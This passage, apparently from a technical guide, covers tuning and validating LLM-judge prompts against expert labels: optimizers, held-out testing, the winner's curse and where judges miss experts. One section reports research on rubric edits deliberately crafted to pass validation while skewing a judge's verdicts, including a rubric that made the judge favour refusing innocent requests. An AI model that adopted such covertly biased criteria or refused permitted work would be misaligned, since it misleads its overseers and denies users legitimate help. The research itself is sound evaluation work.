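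A public dataset provides better evidence. It contains bank customers' questions, sorted into 77 kinds of request, and none of the methods used the test questions to revise the prompt. On those questions, SPEAR raised kappa from 0.79 to 0.93, while GEPA scored 0.82 and MIPROv2's search over instructions scored 0.75. Sorting requests differs from judging answers, but in both tasks the model confuses particular pairs of labels.

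#### Counting which labels the judge confuses

SPEAR's clearest success was on a judge with five labels. The judge checks whether an assistant with a memory of past conversations looked up everything it needed, and its labels include "partial missing tool" and "no missing tools". With the original prompt, kappa was 0.20, because the judge gave the most common label to many items that should have received rarer ones.

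The agent first wrote code for a confusion matrix, a table (like the four counts for the first refund judge) that shows how often the judge gave each label to items with each human label. It found the pair of labels that the judge confused most, read a few of those items, and rewrote the definitions to separate the two. Then it made a new table and did the same for the next pair. Kappa rose to 0.34, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 over the first four rewrites, and finally to 0.98. This was the best of five runs, and the worst reached 0.86. TextGrad's prompt included an instruction to reason more carefully about tools, which doesn't help if the definitions overlap.

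Lu and colleagues conclude from further tests that the agent has to be able to write its own analysis as it goes, so the table alone may not explain its performance. Without Python, the agent reached only 0.21. It reached 0.22 with all the results pasted into its context as text, and 0.23 with a ready-made tool for confusion matrices. The validation set had only about 50 items, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between these scores and the score with Python is very large.

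#### Labels that contradicted the rule

The job-location judge had a different problem. In one run, the agent grouped the judge's errors by the text of the location and found many phrases about commuting. It then checked whether the recruiter had named a city to commute to, and found locations such as "commutable distance to US/EMEA" (EMEA is Europe, the Middle East and Africa). People had labelled these items as passes even though they make no sense as commutes.

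SPEAR rewrote the prompt so that the judge counts only locations stated by the recruiter and fails impossible commutes. That one edit raised kappa from 0.57 to 0.71. The new rule contradicts some of the labels it was meant to match, but it presumably corrected more verdicts than it made wrong.

Lu and colleagues present this as an agent discovering a rule, and the agent should also have stopped to ask a person. When labels contradict a rule, either may be wrong, and the software can't tell which because the human labels are its only evidence. If the refund team's optimizer found that the expert had passed several answers that break the written policy, the team should ask the expert to review those answers before anyone edits the prompt.

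SPEAR needs a strong model. With GPT-4o running it instead of GPT-5.4, kappa on job location was 0.02. A SPEAR run took 30 to 40 minutes and about 16 million input tokens, compared with 49 to 73 minutes and 12 to 13 million for GEPA. Lu and colleagues write that SPEAR settles after two or three evaluations while GEPA needs about 500, but the units differ because one SPEAR evaluation can cover all 130 validation items, while GEPA's count treats each item as a separate evaluation.

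### What GEPA changed in a bank's judges

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of an optimizer's edits. The judges in the paper evaluate an assistant at the digital bank Nubank that helps customers whose cards haven't arrived. Three operations analysts labelled conversations and explained their labels, and the majority label became the standard. GEPA received the labels and the explanations. GPT-4.1 mini was the judge, and GPT-5.1 wrote the revisions to the prompt.

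The table shows how often the judges matched the analysts' majority on the 30 percent of conversations that GEPA never used:

| What the judge checks | Labelled conversations | Always giving the commoner label | Starting prompt | GEPA's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in reissuing a card | 888 | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Whether the assistant collected the address | 90 | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Whether it checked the delivery data | 816 | 57% | 58% | 73% |
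| Conciseness | 246 | 51% | 74% | 77% |

GEPA improved all four, and the gain on delivery data is large and based on a decent number of conversations. The gain for the address judge is less certain because it was tested on only 27 conversations (30 percent of 90). GEPA's prompt got 24 of them right, or 89 percent, compared with about 19 on average for the starting prompt. A judge that always passed would have got 21. The paper gives a margin of error of zero for the 89 percent, but that covers only repeated runs on the same conversations. With so few conversations, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 72 to 96 percent.

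Gupta and colleagues print much of the address judge's prompt before and after. It grew from about 12 lines to about 80. The original asked whether the assistant had collected the address details for a new card, and it also failed conversations in which nobody needed one. GEPA's version works through a series of questions:

1. Does the customer need a replacement card? If not, pass.
2. Is the bank sending a physical card? If not, pass.
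3. Has the customer confirmed the address on file? If so, pass.
4. Otherwise, did the assistant ask for the street and number, city, state and postal code, plus one extra detail such as an apartment number or landmark? Asking vaguely for the "full address" isn't enough.

These are sensible rules, much like the ones the refund team wrote by hand for faulty lamps and gift cards. Someone who knew the bank's procedures could probably have written them after reading a dozen disagreements. The starting prompt was deliberately brief, so the study shows that GEPA can improve on a first draft, but not that it can improve on a prompt a person has carefully revised.

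The paper also reports impressive kappas, but they measure agreement between models. On card reissue, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini rose from 0 to 0.75 after optimization, while accuracy against the analysts rose only from 78 to 82 percent. As Han and Kim found, a clearer rubric can make judges agree with each other without bringing them closer to people. (The zero is also odd. Gupta and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1 mini had given every conversation the same label, but a judge that did so would be right about half the time on this task, not 78 percent.)

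### By hand or by software

In his 2024 guide on hamel.dev, Husain wrote that he usually adjusted judge prompts by hand and hadn't "had much luck with prompt optimizers like DSPy". He wrote that before GEPA, and the results from Dropbox and Nubank are good enough to make the newer tools worth trying. But neither study compared the software with a skilled person who had the same labels and a few afternoons to revise the prompt, so it is still unclear which would write the better one.

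His other argument, that most of the value comes from looking closely at the data, has held up better. An optimizer that edits only the prompt can't add a missing payment record, and it may write a rule to fit a wrong label. A team that starts with the optimizer could end up with 80 lines of instructions and little understanding of its own product.

The search is usually affordable. At the bulk prices Han and Kim paid, 500 judge calls would cost about 90 cents, plus the cost of the model that writes the revisions. The expert labels cost far more. Longer prompts also slightly raise the cost of every later judgment, which matters more when a judge grades thousands of answers a day.

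The simplest optimizers barely search. Granqvist and colleagues used one of these, DSPy's LabeledFewShot, for their drug-discovery judge. It only builds examples from labelled answers and puts them in the prompt, which a team can do by hand in ten minutes.

When a first judge has only 12 disagreements with the expert, reading them is quicker than setting up any of these tools. GEPA is worth using once a team has a hundred or more labels with reasons and several judges to maintain, or has to move a judge to a new model, as Dropbox did. MemAlign suits an expert who can give only a few comments at a time and whose standards are still changing, provided the team accepts a prompt that differs from one item to the next. SPEAR is worth the extra complexity when a judge has many labels or its errors seem to follow a pattern that nobody can find. SIMBA is an easy choice for teams that already use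 MLflow, mainly when a judge gives different verdicts on the same item.

The refund team can reasonably do both. It has already fixed the problems it understands, and it can run GEPA overnight from the revised prompt for a few dollars. If GEPA produces a prompt five times as long that catches 17 of the 20 failures instead of 16, the team should keep the short one.

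## Testing on unseen labels and deciding when to stop

The refund team's final prompt agrees with the policy expert on 92 of the 100 development answers. The team now runs it on the 100 test answers, which have played no part in any revision:

| | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passes wrongly failed | 4 of 80 | 6 of 80 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 88% |
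| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The drop could be due to chance. A judge that catches 80 percent of failures overall would catch 14 or fewer in a sample of 20 about one time in five. But the team should have expected some drop, because it wrote and chose the prompt while it could see the development answers.

### Why the development score is too high

Many of the prompt's rules were written to fix errors on particular answers. One of them counts an item as faulty if the customer says it "is broken, damaged or doesn't work". Suppose a test answer is about a kettle that boils water but trips the fuse. Because the kettle still works, the judge concludes that the customer has changed their mind. The rule fits the complaints the team had read better than it fits complaints in general. Software that revises prompts can overfit more crudely. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research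 Agent* (2026), testing on held-out tasks revealed that some prompts contained training answers word for word.

Choosing the best of many prompts inflates its score, even if nobody tailored the prompts to the examples used for scoring. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose a team has ten prompts that each catch 70 percent of failures in the long run, and tries them all on the same 20 failures. Some will catch 12 and others 16, just by luck. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will catch about 17 on average, or 85 percent, and the team will pick that prompt.

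Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a model of its size. For the best of $K$ prompts, it implies an average overstatement of

$$m_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

Here $e$ is the typical random error in a prompt's measured score, $s$ is how much the prompts' true scores differ, and $m_K$ grows slowly with the number of prompts (1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.77 for sixteen). With 20 failures, $e$ is about 10 percentage points. If the ten prompts are equally good, $s$ is zero and the overstatement is about 16 points. If $s$ is about 10 points, the overstatement is about 11 points, but the chosen prompt is also about 11 points better than the average one. So picking the prompt with the best measured score still makes sense, as long as the team doesn't treat that score as the prompt's true score.

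The luck $e$ includes only errors that the prompts don't share. Ten rewrites of one prompt tend to get the same answers wrong, which makes the effect smaller than in the example.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect. They ran GEPA, the optimizer that the refund team considered running overnight, and scored its prompts on 600 items it had never used. These are the gains in accuracy, in percentage points, when GEPA chose between prompts with only 16 validation items:

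| Task | Gain on the validation items | Gain on unused items |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank customers' requests | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School maths problems | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. The shop's situation is more like another of their runs, in which GEPA started from an already good prompt. With 16 validation items, it reported gains of 25 points on both sorting tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. These tasks have fixed right answers, so the figures may not carry over exactly to a judge, but I expect a judge to do no better because its verdicts can also vary from run to run.

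### Explore, select, evaluate

The remedy is to keep the labels that shape a prompt apart from the labels that measure it. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, divide the labelled items into three parts:

- **Explore** (10–20 percent). Read the errors, rewrite the prompt as often as you like, and finish with a few promising candidates.
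- **Select** (40–60 percent). Run all the candidates on the same items and pick the best. After seeing these scores, make no more edits.
- **Evaluate** (20–30 percent). Run the chosen prompt and report the result.

The shop has 200 answers outside its pool of prompt examples. Dividing them this way might give 30 answers for exploring, 110 for selecting and 60 for evaluating, with 6, 22 and 12 failures respectively. Twelve failures are very few for the final measurement, so the shop instead used one set of 100 for both exploring and selecting, which left 20 failures for the test. The test result is still unbiased, because the test answers had no influence on either step. But using the same set for both steps may have led the team to pick the wrong prompt.

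That risk is real with small sets. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a study of systems that check whether claims have support, two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right. On 120 held-out items, one got ten more right than the other. A team that compares only three or four handwritten prompts can accept this risk.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures how language models favour one side in international conflicts, is a good example of disciplined testing. The researchers calibrated the judge's prompt on 20 pairs of responses in at most two rounds, and fixed the criterion for accepting the second round before they saw its results. They set aside another 179 pairs until the prompt was final, then scored them once. The labels are weaker because the annotators had seen an earlier judge's assessments, so the measured agreement is probably too high for judges that resemble that judge.

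If the refund team reads the six missed failures in the test set and adds a rule for each, the test set becomes a second development set, and the next score on it will also be too high. The team can run the same frozen prompt several times and average the results, as Fang and colleagues recommend for models whose output varies, but it shouldn't report just the best run.

### When there are too few labels to split

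Cross-validation is a standard machine learning method for when labels are scarce. You train a model on four-fifths of the data, test it on the remaining fifth, repeat until every fifth has been used for testing, and average the results. Fang and colleagues point out that this helps less with prompts. Each round of training produces a different model, but a judge with a finished prompt gives the same verdicts however you group the answers, so the average is just its score on the full set.

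Cross-validation works if you repeat the whole revision for each fifth of the answers without using that fifth. Software can do this, but a person revising by hand can't, because someone who has read all 200 answers can't forget 40 of them. The shop could run GEPA five times for a few dollars each, hiding a different 40 answers each time, and pool the results on the hidden ones. Databricks did much the same when it tested MemAlign on 50 notebooks in four groups. The pooled score measures how good GEPA's prompts tend to be on refund answers, which isn't quite the same as how good the prompt in use is.

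For a prompt revised by hand, fresh labels are the better option. The assistant writes new answers every day, and at the pace estimated earlier, the expert could label 100 more in about five hours. Even a small fresh set helps. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final prompts on 64 items that their loops had never used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. They say a team would need a few hundred items to detect a gain of a few points.

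### What 14 out of 20 can tell you

The judge caught 70 percent of the failures in the test set, but the shop wants to know what share it would catch among all the failures the assistant will ever produce. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for that share. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ failures, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

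with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence. With 14 of 20, it runs from about 48 to 85 percent. The judge may catch only half the failures, or it may be better than it looked on the development set.

More labelled failures narrow the range, but slowly:

| Failures in the test set | Caught | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48–85% |
| 50 | 35 | 56–81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60–78% |
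| 200 | 140 | 63–76% |
| 320 | 224 | 65–75% |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many failures, however many answers the expert labels in total. The judge's specificity, 74 of 80, already has a narrower interval (85 to 97 percent), so the expert should next label mostly answers that are likely to be failures. If half of a new batch were failures, reaching 100 failures would take 160 more answers. In a random sample, where one answer in 20 is a failure, it would take about 1,600.

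Comparing two prompts takes fewer labels than measuring either one, because the judge grades the same answers with both. The refund team should also run its first prompt on the test set. Suppose that prompt catches 7 of the 20 failures, and the final prompt catches eight that the first one missed but misses one that the first one caught. If the two prompts were equally good, a split that uneven would happen only about 4 percent of the time. The team can therefore be fairly confident that its revisions helped, even though it can only roughly estimate how many failures the judge will miss.

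*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) used paired comparisons like this at Meta for judges that decide whether an AI agent's code change is good. The test set of 85 changes contained only 13 failures, so catching or missing one failure changed sensitivity by almost 8 percentage points. One judge's revised prompt caught every failure the old prompt had caught, plus three or four more. It also raised more false alarms, which a report of sensitivity alone would have hidden.

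### How judges have done on held-out items

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had models turn facts into sentences, and had LLM judges score from 1 to 5 how faithful the sentences were. The researchers labelled 540 items for tuning the judge's prompt and another 108 to hold out. They tuned the prompt using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, then gave the finished prompt to other judges as well. These are the weighted kappas with the human labels:

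| Judge | 540 tuning items | 108 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

DeepSeek lost about 0.2 on the held-out items, while none of the other judges lost more than about 0.02. If the held-out items had been much harder, the other judges should have dropped sharply too. Only DeepSeek's mistakes had shaped the prompt, so the result points to overfitting, as Kochelka and colleagues suspect, although with 108 items chance may explain part of the gap. It also shows that tuning on several hundred items does not always prevent overfitting.

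Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models are less faithful to facts they believe to be false, and the size of the effect depended on the judge. False facts lowered the score by 0.05 points with Kimi as judge and by 0.18 with DeepSeek.

Results for SPEAR, LinkedIn's prompt-optimizing agent, are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues split the 130 validation items for their hiring judges into a development half and a test half, and scored finished prompts on both. Each cell gives kappa on the development half, then on the test half:

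| What the judge checks | SPEAR | GEPA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound inferences | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.81 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 1.00 |
| Job location | 0.85 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.17 | 0.22 → 0.01 |
| Employment type | 0.820 → 0.377 | 0.48 → 0.69 | 0.50 → 0.16 |

SPEAR's fall on employment type looks like overfitting, and Lu and colleagues disclose it as a possible sign of that. They also think a few borderline items in a test half of 65 could explain much of it. The rest of the table partly supports them. All three methods improved on unsound inferences and got worse on job location, by similar amounts, so the two halves evidently differed in difficulty. That difference can't fully explain the results on employment type, where GEPA improved while the other two got worse. But kappa there also varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.28 when the researchers ran TextGrad's prompt three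 times on the same test half.

With 65 items, a gap of 0.44 is a good reason to distrust the development score, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the prompt overfits.

### Edits that do harm somewhere else

A held-out test is a good guide to the judge's accuracy only on the kinds of answers the test includes. Suppose the team adds the rule "Fail an answer that makes promises the refund policy doesn't contain." The rule works well on refund answers in both the development and test sets. If the shop later uses the same judge for warranty questions, it will fail every answer that correctly promises a free repair, because repairs aren't in the refund policy.

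An edit to the rubric can preserve or improve the judge's accuracy on the validation data while consistently shifting its verdicts away from people's preferences in the domain where it will be used. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) calls this rubric-induced preference drift.

They tested this with judges that choose the better of two responses. Each of the four experiments used one set of human preferences as the benchmark for approving a rubric and a different set as the target domain. The largest drop in target-domain accuracy was 27.9 percentage points, from 82.6 to 54.7 percent. With the same edited rubric, the judge, Qwen3-14B, improved from 68.6 to 70.6 percent on the benchmark.

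In blind comparisons, people and LLMs tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. But one edited rubric for helpfulness favoured shorter responses. When a user with a technical question asked for a short answer, the judge picked one so minimal that it left out useful information. An edited rubric for harmlessness treated not engaging as the safest course, so the judge preferred refusals even when the request was innocent. Both edits are easy to approve if every item you check happens to be one where brevity or caution is right.

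Ding and colleagues got the 27.9-point figure, however, by deliberately searching for edits that would do damage in the target domain. The abstract of *When Rubrics Backfire*, a shorter account of the same effect, gives the figure without mentioning this. When they revised rubrics only to do well on the benchmark, as an honest team would, Qwen3-14B's accuracy in the target domains changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points. This range is a better guide to how much harm ordinary revision is likely to do, though the 27.9 points show how much harm can go undetected in validation.

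The usual safeguards did little in the worst case. Adding examples with correct verdicts to the judge's prompt reduced the loss from 27.9 to 25.3 points, and a majority vote of three judges reduced it to 25.7. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark didn't reduce it, though it roughly halved the loss in one of the helpfulness experiments. The shop needs labels from the new domain, so the expert should label some warranty answers before the judge starts grading them.

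### Looking at slices

The same thing can happen on a smaller scale within one test set. Shahidi and colleagues revised a judge for an agent that speeds up code, using as labels whether its changes were merged or abandoned. Their test set contained changes from both the agent's current workflow and an older one:

| Test changes | Old prompt correct | New prompt correct |
|---|---|---|
| Current workflow | 10 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
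| Older workflow | 12 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Both together | 22 of 33 | 21 of 33 |

The new prompt is better on the work the agent does now and worse on work it has mostly stopped doing, so Meta was right to switch. The two prompts look equally good when both kinds of work are combined. The numbers are tiny, but the researchers had a reason to look at the two groups separately, because the old prompt had been tuned on the older workflow.

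High overall agreement can also hide a problem at one point of a scale. In *GANDR* (2026), a judge of AI-written legal answers easily passed the agreement thresholds that the researchers had set in advance. Yet whenever it gave a 4 for correctness, both annotators gave a 5. This changed no pass-or-fail decision, but a team that ranked systems by their average score would have had to fix it.

### A stopping rule

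Without a rule, a team tends to stop when it runs out of patience or when the score looks good, and stopping on a good score makes the winner's curse worse. Fang and colleagues recommend setting a target for agreement before starting, based on what the labels are for. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), who build judges of AI-written news in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, stop revising when agreement no longer improves or when it reaches the level between human experts. This is a sensible stopping rule, but a judge that meets it may not be good enough to use. Agreement can stop improving while it is still too low to be useful, and if experts hardly agree with each other, a judge can match their level while hardly agreeing with them.

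For that, the shop needs to know what errors cost. Say a bad answer that slips through costs $20 in complaints and lost goodwill, and a false alarm costs $2 of someone's time. Of 1,000 everyday answers, about 50 are bad and 950 are good, so the expected cost of the judge's errors, in dollars, is

$$20\times 50\times(1-\text{sensitivity}) \;+\; 2\times 950\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

A judge that passes everything costs $1,000. The first prompt costs $695 on the development set, and the final prompt costs $295 on the development set and $443 on the test set. Each miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, but good answers are so much more common than bad ones that an extra percentage point of specificity saves $19, while an extra point of sensitivity saves only $10.

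Before opening the test set, the shop could write down this rule:

1. Stop revising when the judge agrees with the expert on the development set as often as the expert agrees with themself, or when two rounds in a row fail to lower the expected cost.
2. Run the frozen prompt on the test set once. Use the judge if its errors cost less than $500 per 1,000 answers.
3. Count the missed failures by issue. Where the judge misses half or more, a person keeps reading those answers until the expert has labelled enough of them to measure the problem.
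4. If the judge costs too much, move the test answers into the development set and have the expert label a new test set before the next attempt.

The judge agrees with the expert on 92 percent of the development set, which matches the expert's consistency when relabelling, so the team stops revising. The judge also passes the test, with a cost of $443. The margin isn't safe, because the cost would be about $660 if the true sensitivity were 48 percent. Ruling out a sensitivity that low with 95 percent confidence would take roughly 250 labelled failures. But $660 is much less than the $1,000 the shop would lose without a judge, so it makes sense to start using this one and keep labelling.

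The results for individual issues are less reassuring. Suppose the judge caught 7 of 8 failures about timing and 4 of 5 about faulty goods, but only 2 of 4 about gift cards and 1 of 3 about tone. Under the third part of the rule, someone at the shop keeps reading the answers about gift cards and the answers to angry customers.

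## Where judges still miss what experts see

Revising the prompt further may well fix the refund judge's errors about gift cards, because the shop's gift-card rules are definite and the expert can write them down. Its errors about tone are harder to fix, because the expert recognises a cold reply on sight but still can't state a rule for identifying one.

### An early measurement

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between judge and expert in two health fields. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers to 25 questions from their own field. GPT-4o wrote one answer in each pair and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the other. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt to act as an expert in the field. Ten lay people per field also chose between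 the answers.

| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts, plain prompt | 64% | 60% |
| Judge and experts, "expert" prompt | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people, plain prompt | 80% | 80% |

The abstract gives only the 68 and 64 percent agreement rates, which depend on the "expert" prompt. Both are modest, because two people choosing at random would agree about half the time.

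The sample is also very small. The judge's percentages are all multiples of four, which fits a score where each of the 25 questions counted once, so the "expert" prompt probably raised agreement by one question in each field. For 16 questions out of 25, or 64 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from about 45 to 80 percent, which includes the rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

In their written reasons, experts identified harms that GPT-4 often overlooked. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it used a couple of vague symptoms to tell the user what condition they probably had. The psychologist explained that patients who read such things arrive with a fixed and possibly wrong idea of themselves. A dietitian wanted an answer for someone with diabetes to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4's explanations mostly repeated details from the question or the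 answers.

GPT-4 also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one. Another psychologist preferred a short list of symptoms because a long one could worry a reader who might have obsessive–compulsive disorder. If anything, the "expert" prompt made this worse. Agreement on clarity in mental health fell from 70 to 40 percent, though this was measured on only about ten questions.

Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the judge sided with lay people because companies tune their models mainly on lay people's preferences. They gave GPT-4 no expert labels, so their figures are a baseline for a judge that has not yet been grounded in them.

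### Newer judges

Researchers have since tested much newer models, and some of these agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InsightPro*, had three experts score 72 ideas for AI research without knowing which system had produced each one. Five LLMs scored the same ideas. Averaged over six qualities, the correlation between experts was 0.57. The correlation with the experts was 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest judge, and 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest. (If the experts' scores were averaged before this comparison, it favours the judges.)

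Soundness was the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other, and the experts also found it the hardest to judge. Another experiment in the study may explain why. When agents wrote up the same ideas in more detail, two judges' average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while their scores for importance fell slightly. So the soundness score depends partly on how fully an idea is described.

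*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.5, which compared ten pairs of reports by automated research systems. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58 percent of the time. With ten pairs, the interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 54 to 80 percent. GPT-4 also scored 68 percent in dietetics, but that was below the experts' level there.

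#### Psychosis

In health, how well judges agree with human labels depends heavily on the criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the psychosis study mentioned earlier, tested three judges on 64 chatbot replies and seven yes-or-no criteria. The judges' majority vote had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human labels, about the same as the best single judge. For individual criteria, the majority vote's kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

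The vote did best on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which a judge can check by looking for a referral. It did worst on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion. Some replies clearly do, as when Llama suggested a "physical or metaphysical" protective barrier to a user who believed that hostile forces were trying to kill them. The researchers think kappa may be low here because the criterion is abstract.

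Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria, but the two people who labelled the replies had no clinical training. They agreed well with each other (kappa 0.80), so the study shows how well judges match careful non-clinicians applying clinicians' criteria. A clinician might have labelled some replies differently.

#### A Polish law exam

The largest gap comes from law. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three LLMs take the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment and need at least 50 points out of 100. The official committee graded the three drafts, and so did GPT-4o:

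| Candidate | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The committee gave all three drafts 0 points out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, and GPT-4o gave each 28. The committee found citations to provisions that didn't exist and to real ones that didn't apply. GPT-4.1 also "invented a problem not present in the case". The two graders differed much less on language, where GPT-4o gave each draft 8 points out of 10 and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3.

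Three drafts on one case are a tiny sample, and the committee knew that AI had written them. GPT-4o is also an old model. But a strict committee is unlikely to explain a gap of 51 to 77 points, and GPT-4o gave the worst draft nearly the same score as the best.

#### Which judges had expert labels

All the judges in these studies worked from written criteria without expert-graded examples, though GPT-4o also had the exam's correct findings. The studies therefore don't measure how much disagreement remains after a team grounds its judge in expert labels, as Dropbox and Nubank did.

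Namazov and colleagues come closer because their prompts included a legal expert's assessments, but their sample was too small to be conclusive. They found that the expert's assessments were stable, while the LLMs often disagreed about the same document.

### Which disagreements a better prompt can remove

A prompt can supply missing knowledge if someone can write it down, as with the refund policy, which fits on a few pages. For the Polish exam, the team could have given the judge the full text of the law, which would have exposed the invented provisions. But deciding whether a real provision applies to a case takes more than the text, and a stronger model may help with that.

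If the judge lacks a fact about the item, the team has to add it, as it did with the gift-card payments. Sometimes the missing fact is about *other* items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges came closest to human raters where the rubric described something visible in the text, and fell short where a grade depended on background, such as how an essay compares with other essays by language learners. The judges may also have been reluctant to give top grades, and the study can't separate the two explanations. In the refund case, the expert might call an answer "unusually vague" after reading thousands of others. The judge sees one answer at a time, so it needs a few examples of typically vague answers for comparison.

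A rubric can also list the right criteria without ranking them. If it lists only accuracy and warmth, it gives no way to choose between a cold answer with the right date and a kind one with the wrong date. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) shows that judges pick a winner anyway. Judges without step-by-step reasoning tended to go with the majority of the criteria, and even a frontier reasoning model left its trade-off unstated. A judge can't recover an unwritten rule by reasoning better, but the expert can often supply one in a sentence, such as "An answer with the wrong date fails, however kind it is."

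#### When experts disagree

No prompt can reproduce labels that contradict each other. But the contradiction may arise because experts are inconsistent or because they consistently apply different rules, so the cause is worth checking. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 LLMs grade the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Examiners and LLMs agreed where the regulations prescribed how to grade. Where they didn't, two examiners read the task one way and the third, examiner A, read it another way, and both readings were coherent.

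Of the 26 LLMs, 22 matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced examiner A's. More capable models came no closer to A's reading. The LLMs had the same materials as the examiners, so the study doesn't show whether seeing some answers graded by A would have changed the LLMs' verdicts. If the shop's policy expert is in examiner A's position, a better model alone probably won't help. The team has to put the expert's reading into the prompt, and it shouldn't choose a judge for agreeing with a panel that outvotes the expert.

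#### What experts can't put into words

*LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), which describes a system for marking school work, draws on older research on tacit knowledge, the part of expertise that people can't fully put into words. Experienced teachers may apply their own criteria before or alongside the written rubric. Similar unwritten criteria may help explain why the judges tested by Mukherjee and colleagues matched people much more closely on checkable requirements than on more subjective rubrics.

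Examples can convey some of what an expert can't explain. The refund team could have the expert label the same 20 curt replies twice, a week apart. If the labels stay the same, the expert is applying a consistent standard, and some of those labeled replies belong in the prompt as examples. If a third of the labels change, revising the prompt further would only fit the judge to noise.

### Remedies and their evidence

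#### Reference answers

A judge can compare the answer it is grading with a reference answer, which is a good answer to the same question. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested references with 11 open models on five sets of human-labelled pairs. GPT-4o wrote most of the references.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Older prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
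| New prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Older prompt with a reference | 74.0% |
| New prompt with a reference and instructions for using it | 79.1% |

It mattered that the instructions told the judge to check facts against the reference and mark down material that went beyond it. Weak judges tended to gain the most. With the new prompt, a reference raised Mistral 7B from 61.2 to 69.6 percent but Llama 3.1 70B only from 85.6 to 85.9. Human-edited references also helped frontier models in a smaller test on deliberately tricky items.

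These were general tasks, and Shi and colleagues leave specialist fields to future work. The Polish exam is a reason for caution, because GPT-4o had the correct findings and still gave failing drafts high marks. A reference helps only with what it covers, and those findings covered matters such as the right fee and who should win, while most of the marks were for legal argument.

The right answer to a refund question also depends on the customer's order, so a single reference answer per question isn't enough. A short note on what a good answer must contain, like the ones Databricks' engineers wrote, would work better for the shop.

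#### A stronger model

Switching models is the easiest remedy to test, since the team only has to rerun the development set. The rise from 0.43 to 0.59 in the InsightPro study shows how much the choice of model can matter when the task depends on general knowledge and reasoning. On the Thai exam, where examiners differed over an unwritten rule, model capability made no difference. A stronger model may detect that an answer about a faulty kettle contradicts the policy, but it still can't determine what the policy expert thinks of a curt apology.

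#### Splitting a criterion and reweighting the parts

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLMs compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and correctness. Two judges agreed on the better response 74.0 percent of the time overall, but 88.2 percent on single attributes. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 23 selected cases. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which qualities matter most.

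Splitting a criterion into attributes makes judges more consistent with each other, but it doesn't give them the expert's priorities. Cao and colleagues learn those from labels. They keep the judge's attribute verdicts fixed and fit a weight for each one. Adapted to the refund case, with one verdict on timing ($t$) and one on tone ($k$), each 1 if good and 0 if bad, the formula is

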